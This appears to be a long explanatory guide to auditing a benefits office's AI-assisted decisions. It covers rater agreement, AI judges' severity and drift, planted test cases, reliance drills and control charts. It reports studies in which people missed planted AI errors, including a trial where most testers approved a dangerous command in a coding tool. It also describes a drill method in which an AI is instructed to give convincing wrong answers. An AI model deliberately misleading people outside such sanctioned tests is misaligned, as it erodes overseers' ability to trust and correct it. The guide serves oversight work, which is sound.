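A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each labelled 94% of decisions "right" at random, without reading the files, would agree 89% of the time but have a kappa of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 AI models as judges of other models' answers, found that raw agreement overstated by tens of percentage points how well the judges could tell good answers from bad.

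van Sassen's team gives a realistic example of the procedure. Two doctors agreed on rules for classifying the supervisors' comments, then separately classified those of ten supervisors. Their kappas ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, depending on what they were classifying. They met again to discuss the differences before dividing up the remaining comments. An office should follow the same order and store each auditor's answer before any discussion, because answers recorded afterwards will agree whatever the auditors first thought. It should also calculate kappa separately for overrides and other claims. Overrides are 40% of the sample and probably harder to decide, so a combined figure won't describe ordinary work.

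Some disagreements between auditors are mistakes that a third auditor can settle, but others show that a rule is unclear. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a way to handle unclear rules in a test of how well people work with AI. A marker who is unsure looks for a written principle that covers the point. If none exists, the test's owner makes a ruling and adds it to the written principles, so that later markers treat similar answers the same way.

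Using reviewers with more expertise reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of using second and third reviewers on 240 skin lesions. Misclassification was lowest when all the reviewers were specialists and every lesion got a second opinion, but early melanomas remained difficult under every strategy. A benefits office will also have claims that are hard to decide however they are reviewed, and it should report how many its auditors could not agree on.

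### From 250 claims to an error rate

Suppose January's auditors settle their disagreements and find 30 wrong decisions among the 100 overrides and 5 among the 150 claims on which officers followed the AI. Those 150 were a one-in-six sample, so each error found in them represents six among all such claims.

| | Claims in January | Re-decided | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
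| Officer overrode the AI | 100 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Officer followed the AI | 900 | 150 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 35 | | 60 |

The weighted error rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The raw rate in the sample is 35 out of 250, or 14%. It is higher because overrides make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of January's claims. The raw rate also depends on how the office samples. If auditors had re-decided 300 of the followed claims and found 10 errors, the raw rate would have been 10% (40 of 400), while the weighted rate would still be 6%.

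The weight of six also magnifies chance differences between samples. Another random 150 claims could easily contain 3 errors or 7, which would scale to 18 or 42. Including every override in the sample does little to reduce this problem. With January's sample, the estimated total would typically be off by about 12 errors, compared with about 13 for a simple random sample of 250. The main benefit of including every override is that the office can count how many were right instead of estimating.

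### The same claim on several desks

An office can measure how consistent its officers are, without knowing the right answers, by giving several of them the same claims. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues used this design in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, with 240 skin biopsies divided into sets of 36 or 48. Pathologists from ten US states diagnosed the same set twice, at least eight months apart. The results show how much a diagnosis depends on who makes it and how often pathologists disagree with their own earlier diagnoses.

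AI advice can reduce disagreement between officers without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose five officers each decide the same 40 claims without the AI. Each gets four wrong, and no two officers get the same claim wrong. On 20 of the claims, then, one officer disagrees with the other four. Each claim has 10 pairs of officers to compare, and on these 20 claims four of the 10 pairs disagree. That makes 80 disagreements in 400 comparisons, or 20%. The officers then decide 40 similar claims with the AI's advice. The AI is wrong on four of them, and all five officers follow its advice on every claim. The disagreement rate falls to zero, but each officer still gets four claims wrong.

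Identical errors are also harder to catch. In the example without the AI, a colleague who took a second look would have corrected any of the mistakes, but a colleague who saw the AI's advice would have repeated them. So a rise in consistency after an office introduces AI is an improvement only if blind re-review shows that accuracy has not fallen.

### When a new auditor joins

Suppose auditor A re-decides January's sample alone and finds an error rate of 6%. In June, auditor B joins, and each takes a random half of the sample. A finds 5% and B finds 8%. The combined rate has risen to 6.5%, although A's own figure has fallen. Because the sample was split at random, B's higher figure probably reflects a stricter standard rather than worse decisions by the officers. If B had replaced A, the measured error rate would have risen from 6% to 8%, and the office couldn't have told whether the officers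 or the auditing had changed.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a larger version of this problem at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent conducts video job interviews. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on nine aspects of the agent's performance, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored 47 interviews in a single batch.

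Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's on the same batches, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito removed the differences between reviewers and smoothed the results, the agent's score showed a rise of 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. The raw average had stayed flat because a stricter reviewer started to pull it down just as the agent improved. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

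The adjustment was possible only because the reviewers overlapped. Within a batch, both scored the same agent, so the difference between their averages measured B's severity. Across batches, A's scores tracked the agent on a single scale. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 from all reviewers' adjusted scores, which is good evidence that the adjustment didn't create the trend.

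The method works only if reviewers do not receive systematically easier or harder interviews within a batch and each reviewer's severity stays constant. Severity was only roughly constant, since the gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. A single correction would not have worked for every aspect either. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays, where a reviewer has to judge how long a pause is too long, but the two largely agreed about whether the video froze. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%.

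Support tickets are consistent with the adjusted scores. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues. However, the applicant mix also changed during those months, and the firm evaluated the agent throughout, so the study can't show that evaluation caused the improvement.

The study examined ratings of an AI agent, so its numbers don't transfer to a benefits office. Every interview in a batch involved the same agent, whereas claims officers differ from one another and may work differently once they know about an audit. The office can still use the study's method of separating the effect of the rater from the effect of what is rated. It should split each month's sample among auditors at random, keep at least one auditor from month to month, and have two auditors decide some of the same claims. If auditor B always received the self-employment team's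 claims, nobody could separate B's severity from that team's performance.

### How often to audit

Zhang and Esposito also give an approximate rule for the best interval between audits:

Interval = √(2c ÷ (kq))

Here c is the cost of an audit, k is the weekly loss from each unit of uncertainty, and q is the rate of drift, measured as the uncertainty added each week. Auditing every h weeks costs c ÷ h a week. Uncertainty since the last audit averages qh ÷ 2, which causes an average loss of kqh ÷ 2 a week. The sum of the two is lowest when they are equal, and solving for h gives the formula.

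Suppose an audit costs the benefits office €4,000. The true error rate typically moves up or down by half a percentage point a week, so q is 0.5², or 0.25. When the office is unsure of the error rate, it will sometimes retrain officers who don't need it or fail to retrain those who do. It estimates that it loses €500 a week this way for each squared percentage point of uncertainty, so k is 500. The best interval between audits is √(2 × 4,000 ÷ (500 × 0.25)), or eight weeks. If q were four times as large, the best interval would be four weeks.

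The rule assumes that an audit measures the error rate almost exactly, but the estimate from January's sample is typically off by about 1.2 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito's fuller formula allows for this and gives an interval of about seven weeks. The value of k is the hardest to defend, because it represents how harmful it is to act on an out-of-date figure. Zhang and Esposito didn't know micro1's values for c and k, so they calculated how long a score stays informative instead. After about five weeks without evaluation, micro1 could no longer have told whether the score had changed by as much as it did after its biggest software release. The plausible range for this estimate was 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement in the score came in a few jumps, which the rule doesn't model.

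They also prove that evaluation is worth nothing if its findings can't change what anyone does. An office with no time to retrain officers or correct the AI would gain nothing by auditing more often.

### Anchor cases

Comparing auditors with each other can't reveal a change they all make. Suppose A and B both start to expect stronger proof of address, and each marks two more claims in every hundred as wrong. The gap between them stays at three percentage points, so the office concludes that its officers have become worse. Zhang and Esposito could not rule out a similar shift at micro1, so they had to assume that the reviewers' shared standard had not changed.

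Auditors can reveal a shared change by re-deciding anchor cases, which are past claims mixed in with new ones at intervals. Anchor cases test the auditors, while planted cases test the officers. Suppose the office puts the same 40 old claims into its January and July audits, and the auditors disagree with the original decision on 6 of them in January and 10 in July. The files and the original decisions are the same, so the auditors must have changed. If the four additional disagreements all depend on proof of address, a written ruling may be enough to restore the old standard.

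Anchor cases stop working if auditors remember them. The office can change names and dates, replace a few of the claims each time and leave long gaps between rounds. Elmore's biopsy trial left at least a year between readings. Auditors must also apply the rules that were in force on the original date, or a new income limit will look like a change in their standards.

### AI models as auditors

A language model could re-decide all 1,000 claims each month at little cost, so sampling would be unnecessary. But AI auditors also differ in how strict they are, and a software update can suddenly change their standards.

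In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient model's. The models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56 and didn't reveal this gap, because correlation doesn't measure how strict a marker is. On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Scoring an essay several times and averaging the results made the scores steadier but no closer to the human marks.

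Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points. Re-scoring 20 anchor essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100. Adjusting a model to match human marks helped only partly. At a pass mark of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After adjustment with 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% but also wrongly passed 16%.

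Newer versions are not reliably stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three AI reviewers of research proposals with their successors. One successor was more lenient, and another gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote different comments on each. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version on about 200 anchor scorings before using it. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, a correction is enough. If the ranking has changed, the organisation has to score its old cases again. If the scores have bunched together, it shouldn't use the new version.

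Agreement among AI auditors isn't much reassurance either. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The models largely agreed on whether comments called for violence, but they didn't use the answer options for that question in the intended order, from mild to severe. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that extra votes from an AI judge add little when its errors are correlated.

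AI auditors, like human ones, need to re-decide cases without seeing the earlier decision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts, sometimes with a note giving a low earlier score that the researchers had picked at random. The note lowered the average score given by seven of the models. In a test on a company's classification data, showing a model a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Telling the model to disregard the note didn't reduce its effect on scores, though a warning did improve accuracy in the company test.

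Peh and colleagues treat an automated marker as another rater, and recommend estimating its severity against human markers and monitoring it across versions. When an AI drafted much of the work, they advise using a marker from a different model family, because language models tend to favour their own text. A similar precaution makes sense for the benefits office, since an AI auditor built on the same model as the claims system might misread the cleaner's payslips in the same way and confirm the denial. Human auditors should therefore re-decide a random share of the claims that the AI auditor passes, as well as those it flags.

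## Testing decision-makers with cases whose answer is known

Blind re-review relies on auditors who make mistakes themselves, and it finds few examples of the error an office most wants to study, which is an officer following a wrong recommendation. January's random sample of 150 followed recommendations contained only 5 such errors. The office can collect evidence faster by planting cases with known answers in its officers' ordinary work, because it can score those decisions immediately.

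Suppose the monitoring group builds a test claim from the cleaner's file. It changes the name, dates and wages but keeps a letter confirming that one job has ended, so the right decision is still to approve. It sets the recommendation to "deny, 84%" and puts the claim in an officer's queue among the real ones. The audit trail records what the officer does, as for any claim. When the officer submits a decision, the software holds it, so no letter or payment goes out. Somebody later tells the officer that the claim was a test and, if they missed the mistake, shows them the letter confirming that the job had ended.

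### Threat images at airports

Airports have long tested security officers this way. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that counting the ones an officer finds is almost useless for measuring the officer's skill. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the officer presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows that the weapon was projected, and the officer checks the bag again without the added image. The officer's hit rate is the share of projected weapons they find. EU rules require extra training for officers whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results.

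In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the hit rate is a good measure of skill. They analysed 1,199,838 projected images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The officers had no AI advice, so the study provides evidence about using planted cases to measure people's skill but can't show how people respond to wrong recommendations.

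The researchers compared officers' hit rates on projected weapons with the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. (There were 1,184 tests according to the paper's abstract and 1,194 according to its methods section.) Officers found the item in 79% of the tests. For an officer whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher than a colleague's, the odds of finding the item were almost 50% higher. The hit rates therefore helped to distinguish stronger officers from weaker ones.

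However, officers found a larger share of the projected weapons than of the real ones, so an officer who finds 90% of projected weapons would probably miss more than 10% of real ones. The benefits office should expect a similar gap. Planted claims can show whether officers are getting better or worse at catching wrong advice, but they are a less reliable estimate of how many of the AI's real mistakes officers catch.

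### How many test cases are enough

An officer who sees five projected weapons may find all of them because they happened to be easy. Reliability measures how far differences in people's scores reflect real differences between them:

Reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance due to error)

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in officers' scores comes from real differences in performance and 30% from chance. Nobody can observe true scores, so Buser and colleagues randomly split each officer's images into two halves and calculated a hit rate for each half. The correlation between the two hit rates across all officers estimates reliability.

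That estimate applies to a test half as long as the original. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

New reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

The formula's predictions closely matched the airport data. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. To find out how many images would give 0.8, rearrange the formula:

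k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.24 ÷ 0.14 = 1.71

The test would have to be 1.71 times as long, or about 171 images. The difference matters because the testing handbooks the researchers cite accept 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

| Reliability | Images needed, starting from 0.7 at 100 images | Images needed in the airport's first half-year | Images needed in its last half-year |
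|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 357 | 728 |

The number of images needed at the airport doubled over the four years because the test had become too easy. As the average hit rate rose, officers' scores bunched together near the top, which left smaller differences to measure. The researchers couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or had started to recognise images they had seen before. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

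A benefits office can't just adopt the figure of 100, because the number of planted claims it needs depends on how much its own officers differ. Suppose officers catch 70% of wrong recommendations on average. If their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 50 planted claims per officer would give a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same reliability would take about 200.

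Even 50 tests per officer is a lot for a small office. If 20 officers share January's 1,000 claims and the office plants 20 more each month, each officer gets one test a month and needs more than four years to reach 50. The office can still measure its officers as a group. If they catch 14 of a month's 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate of 70% is typically off by about 10 percentage points. With a year's 240 planted errors, that would fall to about 3 points. The office could also chart the results to look for a decline.

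### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an organisation deliberately plants mistakes in an AI's advice to see whether people follow it. The researchers count reliance as over-reliance only when the person would have done better alone. They compare the drills to phishing simulations, in which companies send their own staff fake scam emails.

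Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the mistake.** It has to be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. Investigators can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. In the paper's example, such an instruction made GPT-4o mini give a wrong answer, with a convincing explanation, to a medical exam question that it usually got right.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work is the most realistic kind, but it can also do the most harm. Investigators should be more cautious where decisions are urgent or irreversible.
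3. **Run the drill.** People pass if they reject the bad advice. If they try to follow it, the investigators stop them.
4. **Look for side effects.** Investigators check that nobody came to harm, watch for damage to morale, and explain the exercise to the people who took part.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** They start with a warning and move on to training if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

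For example, doctors at a hospital might use an AI to draft emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would insert a small medical error, and the software would block the email if the doctor tried to send it. Doctors could suspend these drills when a message was urgent. For work as dangerous as nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

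A proposed trial would split about 150 medical students into three groups. One would work without AI, another with it, and a third with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial has not been run, so we don't yet know whether drills make people better at spotting mistakes or only more suspicious of the AI.

A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance as the researchers define it, because the person might have got the case wrong without advice. The benefits office could allow for this by removing the advice from a random half of its planted claims. Suppose that over a year officers get 24 of 120 planted claims wrong without advice, and 36 of 120 wrong when given a wrong recommendation. The wrong advice then accounts for about 12 of the 36 errors, since officers would probably have made the other 24 anyway.

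An officer who rejected every recommendation would pass every drill. Peh and colleagues therefore argue that a test should measure how well people catch AI errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Suppose two officers each decide 20 planted claims with wrong recommendations and 20 with right ones:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Right decisions in 1,000 claims with a 90% accurate AI |
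|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 325 |
| Officer B | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 925 |

The last column assumes that each officer would treat ordinary claims the same way as the drills. Officer A has a perfect record on the drills but would do far worse at the job.

People may also respond differently to mistakes that are too harsh and mistakes that are too lenient. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes a randomised experiment in which education experts revised deliberately inaccurate marks on students' work. Labels attributed some of the marks to an AI and others to a person. When the original mark was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the original was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The benefits office should therefore plant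 wrong denials as well as wrong approvals, and report the results separately.

### A dangerous command among routine approvals

Some AI systems ask for approval so often that people may stop reading the requests. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the tool. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text was different. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command.

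Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. People may well become less careful as they approve more commands. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Planting several commands in each session would show whether the same person's attention declined, although anyone who noticed the first would probably look out for more.

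The 13.6% is an uncertain guide to ordinary work for two other reasons. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command didn't threaten their own code, and they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly. Even so, the planted commands were clearly dangerous and 86% of testers approved them. The rate could be quite different among programmers protecting their own work, but the trial is good evidence that requiring people to click to approve a command doesn't ensure that they review it.

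In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how carefully they read the prompts, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same tool presented for approval. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure carelessness either, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. But the rejections show that users are willing to say no to the AI, so a general reluctance to contradict it is a less likely explanation for the 97%.

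### When the AI gets worse during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI deteriorating and protect their decisions from it. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

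Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to give a judgment first and could then change it.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by copying the AI. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than the unassisted initial judgments. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time.

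The researchers expected initial judgments to help people resist bad advice, but found no such benefit. In the last block, participants who had given an initial judgment got 52.08% right, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap in this one block could be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that asking for an initial judgment does harm, but a better reason not to rely on it as a safeguard.

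The initial judgments were still useful as a measurement. Their accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably did not cause the decline in final accuracy. But participants became less confident in those judgments, and their confidence began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

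After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. An office therefore shouldn't assume that its officers will report a failing AI.

The deterioration was much faster and more extreme than most real ones would be, and a slow decline over months of busy work might be harder to notice. But participants also had no patient to examine and little other information, which made mistakes harder to catch. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures.

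### Realistic cases that staff don't recognise

A planted case is a poor test if people can tell it isn't real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport officers rate a random sample of projected images. The officers found visible flaws in 24% of the images and unlikely scenes in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. If officers learn to look for the flaws, their hit rates will improve without making passengers safer.

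A crime laboratory in Houston disguised its tests much better than this. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality division submitted 973 mock cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and identified 51 as tests. The quality division, which is separate from the analysts' sections, studied how real evidence arrived and copied its packaging and wording. It invented names and addresses, and police officers agreed to let it request analyses in their names. To test blood-alcohol analysis, it bought vials with known concentrations and removed the supplier's labels.

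The benefits office could make its tests similarly realistic by adapting closed claims and keeping their poor scans and missing pages. It could ask officers to flag any claim they suspect is a test, to check whether the tests are still recognisable. If officers flag 5 of 20 planted claims but only 10 of 1,000 real ones, they have learned to recognise some of the tests. The office would also have to decide when to reveal each test. An officer learns most from an immediate explanation, but may then warn colleagues who have not yet seen the same claim.

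Disguising test cases is worth the effort because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which forensic laboratories made more errors, both false positives and false negatives, on disguised samples than on declared ones.

Test cases should also vary in difficulty, so testers need to decide how to score uncertain answers. In the Houston laboratory's firearms section, mock cases make up about 5% of the monthly workload, and some include bullets from two guns of the same type. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found that examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, they reported that the evidence was inconclusive. The laboratory accepts this answer when the marks on a bullet are too poor to support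 a conclusion. If it counted every inconclusive answer as a failure, the failure rate on these comparisons would be 40.3%. Before it starts testing, the benefits office needs to decide how to score officers who respond to a planted claim by asking for another document.

Even when test cases look realistic, an office still has to choose which mistakes to plant. It can take examples from blind re-review and appeals, but it can't copy AI errors that nobody has ever found. Those are probably the hardest to spot, so officers are likely to do better on planted claims than on the AI's real mistakes.

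### Rare mistakes and frequent tests

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The added cases, each read by one radiologist, raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, and none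 of them reported recognising a test. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the laboratory test would have thought its radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they missed 30% in ordinary work. An office would risk the same mistake if it tested its officers in a training room on claims where half of the recommendations were wrong.

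Planted cases can create a milder version of this problem by making mistakes more common in ordinary work. Adding 20 wrong recommendations a month makes little difference when the AI already makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims. If the AI made only 10, the planted cases would triple the total, and officers might become more alert than they would be without the programme. The office could plant only two a month, but collecting 20 results would then take ten months.

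Some organisations want this extra alertness, and one purpose of threat image projection is to keep officers used to finding weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether adding many targets could improve cancer screening. Volunteers searched noisy images for a letter T or, in a second experiment, for a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and extra images raised the overall share to 44%. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but also reported more that weren't there. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without, and they advised against a clinical trial.

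Chen and Howe also cite studies of airport officers and of specialists screening for cervical cancer in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability, so the effect may depend on the task. In the benefits office, more frequent drills might lead officers to override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so the office should check both.

### Staff trust and harm to real cases

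Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff worry that their employer might trick them at any moment. People might also become too sceptical of good advice, or avoid drills by switching to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. An office can reduce resentment by telling officers about the programme, its purpose and who will see the results, while keeping the timing secret. All 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had agreed to take part, and the airport's officers also knew about the projected images.

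Officers have good reason to object if managers punish them on the basis of a few tests. Suppose all 20 officers are equally good, each catching 70% of planted errors, and each gets one test a month. The chance that an officer misses two in a row is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so in any two months about two of the 20 would fail both tests through bad luck alone. The office should therefore use individual results only for feedback until it has enough of them to be reliable.

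Planted cases also take time away from real claimants. At 15 minutes each, 20 planted claims a month would use five hours of officers' time. The office should count them towards officers' quotas, or officers will have to rush other claims to make up the time.

The most serious risk is that a test affects a real person. In the mammogram study, the researchers blocked the planted cases from receiving any official interpretation, and a radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. The Houston laboratory uses staff members' fingerprints to make its mock evidence. It restricts these cases to property and other non-violent crimes because examiners search prints from such crimes only in a local database, so the staff's prints are not searched against state and national records.

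In the benefits office, a deliberately wrong recommendation on a live claim could deny somebody money if the software failed to hold the decision. Even if the software held it, the claimant would have to wait while somebody corrected the file. The office can avoid both problems by planting wrong recommendations only on invented claims or altered copies of closed ones. It can also keep these test claims out of the data it uses to retrain the AI.

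## Telling a real change from chance

Blind re-reviews and planted cases give the office new figures every month, and those figures move even when nothing about the officers, the AI or the claims has changed. Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a month and each has a steady 6% chance of a wrong decision. It would average 60 errors a month, but in about one month in three it would make fewer than 53 or more than 67. Auditing only a random 250 of those claims adds more random variation, so in about one month in five the audited rate would be at least two percentage points higher than the month before. If a manager asks for an explanation each time, staff can usually find some event that month to cite, even when the change was due to chance.

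### Control limits for a monthly audit

A control chart plots a metric over time with an upper and a lower limit, and a point outside these limits is a reason to investigate. Walter Shewhart introduced these charts in manufacturing about a century ago. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) explain in *The I′-chart* that control charts separate common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which comes from something specific, such as a new version of the AI.

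The limits usually lie three standard deviations either side of the average. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), from an NHS trust in London, gives:

Limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a 6% error rate and 250 randomly drawn claims, the limits are 0.06 ± 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 250), or 1.5% and 10.5%. So 4 to 26 errors in a month is unremarkable, but 27 or more should start an investigation. According to *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts* (Wheeler, Davis and Brilli, 2018), more than 99% of points fall inside such limits for most stable processes. In this example, chance alone would put a point outside them about one month in 400. The formula assumes a simple random sample, so an audit that includes every override, like January's, needs its own calculation.

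Smaller samples need wider limits. If the auditors checked only 100 claims one month, the upper limit would be 13.1%. Anhøj and colleagues give the example of a clinic for children with diabetes, which saw far fewer children than usual in April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown. On a chart with the same limits for every month, the average blood sugar reading for that April was above the upper limit. Once the limits were adjusted for the number of patients, the reading was within them.

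The limits also depend on a good estimate of the normal rate. Anhøj and colleagues consider them less reliable when they are based on fewer than about 20 to 25 points, or around two years of monthly audits. An office that calculated its limits from January alone should treat them as provisional.

Even so, using control limits is better than reading the raw figures. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* notes that people tend to focus on the latest or most extreme point in a chart, whether or not it is within the normal range. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which surgical teams that used control charts had fewer bad outcomes.

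They are weak at detecting small, lasting changes. Suppose the true error rate rises from 6% to 9%, adding 30 wrong decisions a month. The audit would have only about a 19% chance of finding 27 or more errors in any month, so the alarm would take five months on average. By then, about 150 more claimants would have received a wrong decision.

### Adding up small departures

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, catches such changes sooner because it tracks a running total instead of each month's result separately. Every case adds to the total or subtracts from it, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Feng and colleagues' method for monitoring a medical model also uses a CUSUM.

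Suppose the office plants claims with wrong recommendations that are a little easier to spot than the AI's real mistakes, and officers normally miss 20% of them. It wants to know if an officer's miss rate has risen to 35%. Each result gets a score equal to the natural logarithm of how likely it is at the worse rate, divided by how likely it is at the accepted rate:

- A miss adds ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20) = 0.560.
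- A catch adds ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80) = −0.208.

The total never falls below zero. If it could, an officer who did well for a year would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would go unnoticed until it had cancelled out that total.

| Planted claim | Result | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catch | 0 − 0.208, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | 0 + 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 3 | Catch | 0.560 − 0.208 | 0.352 |
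| 4 | Catch | 0.352 − 0.208 | 0.144 |
| 5 | Catch | 0.144 − 0.208, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Miss | 0 + 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 7 | Miss | 0.560 + 0.560 | 1.120 |
| 8 | Catch | 1.120 − 0.208 | 0.912 |
| 9 | Miss | 0.912 + 0.560 | 1.472 |
| 10 | Miss | 1.472 + 0.560 | 2.032 |

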